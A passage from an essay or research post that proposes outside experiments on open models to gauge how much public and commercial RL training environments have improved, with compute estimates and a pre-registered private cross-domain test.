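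Outsiders can run the same experiment on open models. They could assemble the environments that were public at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, train copies of one base model on each collection with equal compute, and test the trained models on private tasks. A small version needn't take much compute. If each run took the roughly 1,100 GPU-hours that Zeng and colleagues used on their new environments, three collections with four repetitions each would take about 13,200 GPU-hours, around 3% of what Khatri and colleagues used.

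Such a study would show how much public environments have improved, but that may be weak evidence about the private ones that labs buy. Including retired commercial environments would provide better evidence. An environment from 2025 might now be cheap enough for researchers to buy, and selling it to them would cost the vendor few future sales.

Outsiders could also build a private test covering a dozen kinds of work, including a few for which no vendor seems to sell environments, and run it on every major release with the same token budget. If performance on those few improved as fast as on the rest, that would be evidence of broad improvement, from transfer or from better base models. If it fell steadily behind, that would suggest that labs are still building in skills one domain at a time. The outsiders would have to choose the domains and write down their forecasts before the next models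 were released, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.
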